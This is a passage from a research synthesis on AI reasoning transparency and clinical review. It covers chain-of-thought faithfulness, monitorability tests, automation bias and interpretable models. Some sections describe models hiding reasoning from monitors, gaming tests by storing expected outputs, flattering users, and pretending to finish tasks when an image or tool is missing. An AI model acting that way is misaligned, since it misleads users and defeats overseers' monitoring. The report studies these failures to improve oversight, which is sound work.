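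According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and they don't transfer directly to medicine. But few bedside calculations would take such a student 40 minutes, so the dosing example above may already be out of date for the strongest models.

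OpenAI traces part of the change to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure success at this stage by *perplexity*, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps, and that some design changes have the same effect. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence for the link with perplexity and calls on all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

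If lower perplexity reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning, developers can't preserve readable reasoning just by rejecting unusual designs. Lowering perplexity is one of their main goals, so ordinary progress would reduce that need as a side effect.

Developers could at least report such changes, as Korbak and colleagues recommend. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote that recommendation.

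There is little sign so far that more capable models give more faithful accounts of themselves, as some people expect. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning became less faithful as models grew, and Young found no strong relationship either way. But even if the limit on what models can solve without written steps rises, problems beyond it will still need those steps, as long as developers keep to designs that pass intermediate results through text.

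### Training models to depend on what they write

Developers could also try to make stated reasoning more informative through training, most obviously by rewarding faithful reasoning. But this requires someone to recognise which reasoning is faithful, and rewarding reasoning that only looks faithful may teach models to produce more of it. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt by Tanneru and colleagues that penalised inconsistencies but had only partial success, because on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that hadn't caused the answer.

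A 2026 method by Hase and Potts gives the reward a firmer basis. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) summarises it as rewarding a model when its reasoning helps a second model predict how the first would respond to altered versions of the question. If the reasoning leaves out the professor, the second model will presumably predict wrongly when the professor is removed from the question. Another method trains models to say when they are exploiting a flaw in a task. Zaman and Srivastava question how far it generalises, because the researchers tested it on cases very similar to the training cases.

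Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They picture information flowing from the prompt (*P*) through the chain of thought (*C*) to the answer (*A*). A model can also take a shortcut straight from *P* to *A*. They call reasoning faithful when it meets three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** someone who saw only the reasoning could tell what the answer would be. Formally, the uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning, *H*(*A* | *C*), is low.
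- **Completeness:** once that person has read the reasoning, seeing the prompt as well would tell them almost nothing more about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning would change the answer.

When the professor changes the answer from B to D but the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the second condition isn't met, because a reader who knew about the professor could predict the answer better than one who had only the reasoning. Unlike Barez and colleagues, Jia and colleagues don't require the reasoning to be sound, so a bad argument counts as faithful if the answer depends on it.

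Reasoning models usually learn by attempting a problem, receiving a score and then adjusting their parameters. One new method blocks the direct connection from the prompt to the answer during the adjustment, so the model has to improve its answers through its written reasoning. Another leaves the connection in place but stops the model from learning through it. A third lets only the written reasoning shape the adjustment directly, and a fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes the direct connection less reliable.

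Jia and colleagues tested these methods on two tasks. The first was arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right three times out of four. The second was repairing faulty computer programs, where a model could pass the visible tests by storing the expected results without fixing anything. After the new training, the models' reasoning revealed such shortcuts more often. In another experiment, models practised mathematics without hints and were then given wrong hints, which they followed less often in some settings.

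The models had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Success was also hard to measure. When Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models whose mention rates they already knew, one measure of necessity ranked the models in the wrong order, and they came to rely mainly on other measures.

The approach is promising because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether reasoning sounds honest. It also works against the trend that OpenAI and the AI Security Institute describe, since it would encourage models to use their written reasoning even for problems they could solve without it. But a hospital can't do this training on a model it rents, and no one has tested whether the effect would hold in a much larger model on tasks as quick as assigning a triage category.

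## Does reading the reasoning help reviewers catch errors?

If a model's stated reasoning helps a nurse catch more wrong triage categories, the hospital has a practical reason to ask for it, even when the reasoning is incomplete. The same is true if it helps a program that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious cases. In tests so far, the reasoning has helped programs much more consistently than people.

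### Three ways to test a machine reviewer

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues had one language model review the output of another. The reviewer had to answer a specific question about the other model's behaviour, such as whether a piece of information had influenced its diagnosis. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), lists 13 tests, which establish the correct answers in three ways so that the reviewer's can be marked.

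*Intervention tests*, such as the hint test, change the input and look for a change in behaviour. In one health test, a model diagnoses patients from real, anonymised records, and the testers include a section of the record, such as the laboratory results, in only some runs. If the model gives a certain diagnosis more often when it has the results, the results must have influenced it, and a good reviewer should find signs of that influence in the output. Another health test adds the patient's own opinion about what is wrong.

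*Process tests* use problems with only a few known solution methods. In one, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three methods, all based on special relativity. A model that gets the speed right has almost certainly used one of them, so the reviewer should be able to find it in the output.

*Outcome tests* look for behaviour that testers can establish from the result. In one, testers ask a model about a chart but remove the image. If the model answers as if it had seen the chart, it has misled the user, and the reviewer's task is to notice this. A hospital could have the same problem with a missing X-ray.

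### How the score works

Guan and colleagues score a reviewer by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is the true positive rate (the share of cases with the behaviour that the reviewer flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of cases without it that the reviewer clears). A reviewer that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0.

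The score is the product of the true positive and true negative rates. It doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so testers can compare a model that often follows patients' opinions with one that rarely does. F1, a more familiar measure, combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged cases that show the behaviour. If a reviewer correctly classifies 99% of the cases with the behaviour and 99% of those without it, the score is 0.98 whether the behaviour appears in half the cases or in 1% of them, while F1 falls from 0.99 to 0.66.

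The health tests need an adjustment because nobody can be certain which individual diagnoses depended on the added information. Suppose a model diagnoses kidney failure in 25 of 100 runs without the laboratory results and in 85 of 100 runs with them. The laboratory results must account for at least 60 of those 85 diagnoses, or 71%, so a reviewer that flags 71% of them gets a full score. If the laboratory results actually influenced 80 of the 85, the reviewer could miss 20 and still get a full score. In the process tests, the testers had no sound way to measure false alarms, so they assumed there were none and set the true negative rate to 1. Both choices somewhat inflate the scores.

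*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score but treats monitorability as a property of the model under review, regardless of which program reviews it. Guan and colleagues think it also depends on the reviewer. For example, a reviewer that can't read French can't monitor a model that reasons in French, even if the reasoning is accurate. Their view is safer for a hospital, because its reviewing program may be weaker than the one used to calculate a developer's published score.

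### What the reasoning added

The reviewer was usually GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025. Its scores were middling when it saw only the other model's actions and final answers, and much higher when it saw only the reasoning. It generally scored best when it saw all three. OpenAI reports that the reasoning gave reviewers a substantial advantage in almost every setting. Longer reasoning also tended to raise the scores, so reviewers can score higher on a small model that reasons at length than on a larger one that doesn't.

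Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, helped the reviewer further, mostly because the reviewer could read the new reasoning the model wrote before replying. A reviewer that saw only the reply gained less, so a nurse who can question a model but can't read its reasoning shouldn't expect much from asking.

Some behaviour remained hard to detect. One test asks models to judge personal disputes from an online forum and checks whether they favour the user. Reviewers were very poor at finding signs of this favouritism in the reasoning. They also missed some cases where a model pretended to have completed a task despite a missing image or broken tools. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie takes so little thought that the model doesn't need to write that thought down.

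All the reviewers were OpenAI models, which may find other OpenAI models easier to read. A bigger problem for the hospital is that the health tests measure whether a reviewer can tell what influenced a diagnosis, not whether the diagnosis is wrong. In the test with patients' opinions, the testers made every opinion correct, so a reviewer that flagged every diagnosis influenced by an opinion would mostly flag correct diagnoses. The study is good evidence that stated reasoning contains information about a model's behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how many misdiagnoses a reviewer would catch.

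### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the hospital finds a program that catches 80% of wrong outputs and clears 95% of correct ones. Its score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, far above the 0.25 for guessing. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the program catches 80 of the 100 errors. But it also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, or 495. Only 80 of the 575 flagged outputs, about 14%, are actually wrong.

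| Reviewing program | Share of outputs that are wrong | Score | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, clears 95% | 1% | 0.76 | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% |
| Catches 95%, clears 80% | 1% | 0.76 | 95 of 100 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Catches 80%, clears 95% | 10% | 0.76 | 800 of 1,000 | 450 | 64% |

The score is 0.76 in every row because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. This makes it fair for comparing models, but the hospital can't use it to work out how many alarms its staff will face.

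Alarms can still be worth having when only 14% of them are correct. The 575 flagged outputs include 80 errors, while 575 outputs chosen at random would include about six. Checking every alarm at five minutes each would take staff 48 hours, or 36 minutes for each error caught. That time is worth spending if the error would have sent home a patient with a heart attack. But nurses who find that six out of seven alarms are false may stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be correct, the program would have to clear about 99.2% of correct outputs while still catching 80% of the errors.

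Guan and colleagues say that, anecdotally, false alarms haven't been a big problem for similar programs that watch OpenAI's own coding agents for deception. They think catching misbehaviour matters most in safety-critical uses, as long as false alarms aren't too frequent.

### Radiologists who saw a model's steps

Someone still has to investigate each alarm, and in many hospitals people would be the only reviewers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

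Radiologists who saw the reasoning steps were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than the group who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Some of this gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 in the short form. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every form, and found that the steps made no significant difference. They note that this leaves out the cases in which the advice mattered most. Another of their analyses, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured the steps.

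Spitzer and colleagues believe the steps helped radiologists tell good advice from bad, but their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the steps gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% or 31% for those who saw the short form, depending on whether its brief explanation was sound. So the steps didn't make radiologists any better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the steps did accept correct diagnoses a little more often, but they did so whether the steps were correct (91%) or contained mistakes (94%), which suggests they didn't read them very closely. The ranked list misled radiologists far more often. When its top suggestion was wrong, they gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases.

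GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the cases with steps, so a different set of cases might give different results. The radiologists also had as long as they liked, unlike a nurse in a busy emergency department.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors that had a similar result. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

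### Higher acceptance of good and bad advice

When an AI model is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that earlier studies that seemed to show the benefits of explanations had used models more accurate than people. In one of these studies, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with a model that explained its answers. The model alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better to copy all its answers.

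Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for an answer to the logic question.

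People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations did not improve results significantly more than showing the model's confidence did. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy often rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study, explanations increased acceptance less when they also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, presumably because people then considered the alternative.

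This could also explain the radiologists' results. GPT-4 was more accurate than they were, and the steps seem to have led them to accept more correct diagnoses without helping them reject wrong ones. The hospital would still benefit, but mostly because the model was accurate.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and the usual medical sources. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

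Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial didn't vary how much explanation came with the advice, so it can't show whether reasoning helped or hurt. But training, more than twelve minutes per case and the freedom to ignore the advice weren't enough to protect the doctors from the planted errors.

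Experience offers some protection against an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong that often, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem in clinics. But they might also be less prepared for rarer errors.

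A follow-up trial tested a way to direct doctors' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors with AI training who could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

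The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic lights. Still, it suggests that it would be sensible to have programs screen everything and people review the cases the programs flag as doubtful. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the base-rate problem would be much worse on a ward, where errors would be rarer.

### Heatmaps that revealed the fault

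A systematic fault in a model, like the asthma rule, is harder to deal with than scattered mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice such a fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause of acute respiratory failure in each of several patients.

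The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six with AI predictions. For three of these, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations as X-ray heatmaps, like the saliency maps Rudin criticised.

| Change in clinicians' accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
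|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The explanation therefore contained evidence of the fault, but clinicians still didn't benefit much from it.

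A faithful explanation is of little use to someone who can't interpret it. The written explanation "the patient is over 80, so pneumonia is likely" might have worked better than a highlighted bone. But the experiment didn't test written explanations, and a language model with the same bias might not write one that reveals it.

Heatmaps added little accuracy even when the model had no deliberate fault. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It was 88.5% when they also had explanations, which wasn't a significant improvement over predictions alone.

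### A transparent model can hide its mistakes

Rudin would respond to such results by dropping the explanations and using a model people can follow from the start. But *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that a transparent model can also make errors harder to notice. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. For each flat, everyone saw the model's inputs and the same predicted price, but only some saw the full calculation, a sum of features multiplied by weights.

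People who saw a calculation with only two features were best at predicting the model's output. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people using an opaque model with eight features. And when a flat had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's price estimate much too high, people who could see the calculation were *less* likely to correct the error.

The likely cause was information overload, with participants studying the weights and overlooking the unusual flat. When the researchers added a note flagging unusual flats, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated each price themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw the calculation corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

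The participants were members of the public estimating flat prices, whereas a nurse who uses CURB-65 every day wouldn't need to study its five items. The experiments also didn't test experts who inspect a model before anyone uses it, which is how researchers found the asthma rule. But they do weaken the assumption that a transparent model automatically makes the clinician using it at the bedside a better reviewer.

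### Which mistakes readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to each read one piece of an AI model's reasoning about a moral question, such as whether the behaviour in a picture and its caption was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had altered the rest to leave out an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail.

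Workers reported an error in 69% of the texts with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts. Guan and colleagues use a score for machines that multiplies the share of errors detected by the share of sound cases correctly passed. By that score, the workers got 0.58 for contradictions, 0.56 for invented details, and 0.33 (0.394 × 0.845) for missing steps, which is not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

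Omissions were also the most common of these errors in the unaltered reasoning of six models. This is a problem for the hospital, because when stated reasoning hides the influence of a hint, or of a past asthma diagnosis, it usually does so by leaving something out. Workers who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report an error in its reasoning. When the researchers added confident phrases such as "it is evident that", workers found fewer errors, although they said they trusted the model no more than before.

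The format of the reasoning also affects how well reviewers catch errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual questions and showed the solutions to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the error in 95.5% of cases and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions. When shown little more than a direct answer, they located the error in 60% of cases, though that format has few steps where an error could be located.

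Most participants chose the format that splits a problem into smaller ones as the best for locating errors, but it had the highest rate of false alarms, at 20.8%. The overall favourite, a plan followed by its execution, had a rate of 19.2%, and participants located only 57.1% of its errors. Lim and colleagues recruited participants through announcements in university classes, and there were only 50, so a few answers could change these percentages noticeably. Even so, a hospital that picks a format by asking nurses which one they like could easily choose a poor one.

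### When review helps

People were good at finding planted errors in arithmetic and logic, but did badly with heatmaps and missing steps. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the errors were to check. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people check only when the effort is low enough.

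Drug doses are well suited to review because checking the written steps is easier than calculating the dose. But to check a judgement such as "this chest pain sounds muscular", the nurse would have to examine the patient again, which is the work the model was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, so they check least where nobody else is likely to spot the error either.

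Specific references make a model's reasoning easier to check. A nurse can confirm "potassium 6.8 in this morning's blood test" in seconds, but has to search the record to check "blood tests are concerning". The reference has to lead to the original result, because further text from the same model may repeat the same mistake.

Reviewers also need time and must use it well. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which false information was planted in a model's responses. The participants who were misled least tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the response and then work more independently. Those who were misled most kept going back to the response throughout the task. For the nurse, looking at the patient is equivalent to reading the task, and a nurse with one minute may have to choose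 between that and reading the model's steps.

### When the text makes review worse

A plausible explanation can lead a reviewer to skip a check they would otherwise have made. If a triage model that follows the asthma rule writes only that the patient is alert and has normal blood pressure, the nurse may confirm both, find no mistake and become more confident in the wrong category. Without the text, the nurse might have started with the patient's history and noticed the asthma.

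Whether the text helps overall depends on how often it reveals an error and how much it reduces other checking. Let *v* be the share of the model's errors that are visible in its reasoning. Nurses catch a share *a* of the visible errors and *b* of the hidden ones, and they would catch a share *c* of all errors if they had no text. Reading the reasoning helps only if

*va* + (1 − *v*)*b* > *c*.

Suppose a model makes 400 errors, and nurses who don't see its reasoning catch 30% of them, or 120. A quarter of the errors are visible in the reasoning, and nurses who read it catch 80% of those 100. The other 300 come with reasonable-looking explanations, so these nurses check less carefully and catch only 10%. They catch 80 + 30 = 110 errors in total, ten fewer than without the reasoning. With these catch rates, at least 29% of the errors would have to be visible for showing the reasoning to increase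 the total caught. If nurses with the reasoning still caught 30% of the other 300, they would catch 170 in total.

How much checking people gave up varied across the experiments. In Bansal's experiments, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, and GPT-4's ranked list misled radiologists badly. But GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning barely changed how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses, and the heatmaps did no measurable harm. A hospital therefore can't assume that showing the reasoning will be harmless, or that it will make nurses careless.

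The hospital could protect independent checking by having nurses choose a category before they see the model's, as some participants did when pricing flats. But nurses who commit first may be harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a view, but made little difference afterwards. If the model is much more accurate than the nurses, the hospital could lose more when nurses ignore correct advice than it gains when they reject wrong advice.

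## What inspectability costs in accuracy, money and time

A hospital that insists on a model whose reasoning its staff can follow may lose some accuracy, and will probably spend more money and staff time. The loss depends mostly on the kind of data. It is often small for predictions from a table of patients' ages, pulses and test results, for example, but can be much larger for X-rays or doctors' notes.

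### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. On tabular data with meaningful columns, complex models often do no better than much simpler ones. The three-rule model for predicting arrests, which a program found in under a minute, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

The reason is that many different models often fit the same table of data almost equally well, as Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They compared seven methods on data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, using 23 facts about people's credit histories to predict who would default on a loan. Accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%, and each method's result varied by about two percentage points between test samples. A readable model that adds up points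 scored highest. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%, and a decision tree with seven end points scored about 72%. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, because the organisers thought no accurate readable model existed.

These near-ties arise partly because outcomes depend on chance. If two applicants have identical files and only one repays, no model can get both right. When there is a lot of this noise, a complicated model tends to learn chance patterns in the training data that don't recur, so its extra complexity adds little accuracy. Rudin and colleagues point out that bail, lending and healthcare data are usually noisy in this way.

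The next step is to show that some of the good models will be simple. Suppose every complicated model has a simple neighbour that makes nearly the same predictions. If there are many good complicated models and they differ enough from one another, each will have a different simple neighbour, and most of those neighbours will be good too. A more varied set of good models should therefore contain a larger number of simple ones.

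The argument depends on the assumption about neighbours, which can fail. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests checking this by running several very different methods on the data. If they perform about equally well, an accurate simple model probably exists. If one complex method performs far better than the rest, the hospital has reason to expect a trade-off between accuracy and inspectability.

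Having many good models also complicates the explanations drawn from a readable one. In the FICO data, scrambling one variable, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, raised the boosted trees' error by 18% but the best readable model's error by only 1%. A bank could therefore truthfully tell an applicant why its model refused them, even though an equally accurate model would have refused them for a different reason or approved the loan. Rudin and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because the bank can search the good models for one that treats groups more equally.

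### The gap in recent benchmarks

The FICO data are only one table. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets for *TabArena* and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. Their benchmark includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a version of the readable model made of graphs that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. The EBM's main rivals are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

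TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of their comparisons. The table gives results from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Each model except Kumo-Tabular combines several tuned versions. The last column shows the average percentage by which the error of the best model on each dataset was lower than that of the listed model.

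| Model | Type | Elo | Best model's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | Readable graphs | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, the EBM should beat LightGBM about 29% of the time and Kumo-Tabular about 2% of the time. But a win can be very narrow. Judging by the last column, the EBM's error was only about 4% higher than LightGBM's, while Kumo-Tabular's was about 17% lower than the EBM's. These figures are rough because averages over different datasets don't convert exactly. At these ratios, if the EBM put 20% of patient pairs in the wrong order of risk, LightGBM would get about 19% wrong and Kumo-Tabular about 17%.

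*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost. That is true at default settings, where the EBM is rated 1,192, XGBoost 1,209 and LightGBM 1,184, although CatBoost is well ahead at 1,361. Tuning and combining several versions of each model raises the EBM's rating by less than XGBoost's or LightGBM's, but by more than CatBoost's. The EBM's best rating also calls for caution, because a combination of several EBMs is harder to read than one.

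Kumo-Tabular is one of a newer group of models trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. These models can make predictions about a new table without further training. Because of their lead, the claim by Rudin and colleagues that black boxes have "no performance advantage" over interpretable models is too strong as a general statement about tables. It may still be true of a particular hospital's data, so the hospital should run the comparison itself.

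Rudin would object that a benchmark leaves out much of the benefit of a readable model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came when the team interpreted the results, found problems in the data and corrected them. The team's most accurate final models were simple. Erickson and colleagues didn't allow such improvements to the columns, and they acknowledge that allowing them could change the rankings.

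TabArena also splits each dataset at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases, though a hospital's future patients may not. The BeyondArena benchmark includes tests on later periods or on groups missing from the training data. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that a tuned linear model should beat tuned LightGBM in about 25% of BeyondArena's classification comparisons, but only 8% of TabArena's overall. The benchmarks contain different tasks, so this difference doesn't prove that changing conditions favour simple models, but it is a reason for a hospital to test models on its own recent patients.

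There is less evidence on which readable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 of them, notes that most benchmarks focus on general-purpose methods. The gap may narrow if researchers can make the newer models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one attempt, GAMformer, which uses a pretrained model to produce a readable model's graphs in a single pass.

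### Images and free text

The case for simple models is much weaker for images. Each column in a patient table means something, such as age or potassium level, so a short formula can use it. A single pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing, so a readable formula made of pixels is unlikely to be nearly as accurate as a good image classifier. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

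An opaque image model can also be accurate for a bad reason. Rudin describes a neural network that responded to the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. Such a model may become less accurate when the hospital buys new equipment. If some of an opaque model's accuracy comes from shortcuts that won't last, a hospital that rejects it gives up less accuracy than the test results suggest.

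Free text is similarly difficult for readable models. Someone can turn a doctor's notes into columns such as "chest pain: yes", but this loses any detail that has no column, such as how the patient described the pain. TabArena can't measure how much accuracy is lost this way, because it starts with data already in a table.

### When a regulator should allow complex models

Even when complex models are more accurate, a regulator might ban them to stop companies from hiding something in them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when such a ban is worthwhile. In its main example, a lender builds a model to predict who will repay. The regulator also wants good predictions, but in addition wants either similar scores for minority and non-minority applicants or a model that still works in a recession.

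The regulator can't take in a model with hundreds of variables, so it sees only a simple description. This is a linear regression showing how the lender's scores rise or fall with a few chosen variables. The regulator has two options. It can ban every model too complex for such a description to cover completely, which gives it full control. Or it can allow a complex model but dictate the numbers in the description, in which case the lender's best response is

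final score = part set by the regulator + remainder chosen by the lender.

For example, the description might include past defaults but not home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against their houses. The regulator then controls how past defaults affect the score, but the lender still decides how the credit lines affect it. That matters if people with such credit lines usually repay in good times but often default in a recession.

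Let *f*ᴸ be the scores the lender would choose and *f*ᴿ the scores the regulator would choose. The regulator should allow complex models if

the part of (*f*ᴸ − *f*ᴿ) that the description misses < the part of *f*ᴿ that a simple model misses,

with both parts measured as average squared differences. The left side is the harm the lender can still do out of the regulator's sight, and the right side is the accuracy that a ban would sacrifice. A ban is worthwhile when the conflict is large and hard to describe, or when a simple model would be nearly as good anyway. If Rudin is right about a particular table, the right side is close to zero and a ban costs little.

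The left side also shows which variables the regulator should ask about. A targeted explanation covers the variables most closely related to the disagreement between the lender and the regulator, so it leaves the lender less room to act against the regulator's wishes than a general explanation does. A general explanation, which is roughly what many explanation tools are designed to give, covers the variables that account for most of the variation in scores, but the lender and regulator may agree completely about those. In the example, past defaults might explain more of the scores than credit lines do, even though the whole disagreement is about credit lines.

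A different result applies to a hospital buying a model from a company whose other customers have younger patients. If the hospital and the company agree on each patient's risk, a flexible enough model can suit both, because it can fit young and old patients separately. A simple model has to compromise between them, and the best compromise for the company's patients may be poor for the hospital's. Requiring a simple model could therefore create a conflict between the hospital and the company. However, the result assumes plenty of data, and a hospital often has few records of the patients it most needs to know about.

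### What happened with credit data

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables, and their simple model was a linear regression with five. Both predicted whether the person would repay over the next two years, and the imagined lender approved anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying. The files didn't record race or ethnicity, so the researchers estimated them from names and addresses.

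In the first test, the regulator wanted to reduce the difference in scores between minority and other applicants. The approval gap below is the difference in approval rates, and the prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome.

| Credit model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restrictions | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
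| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | Near zero | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

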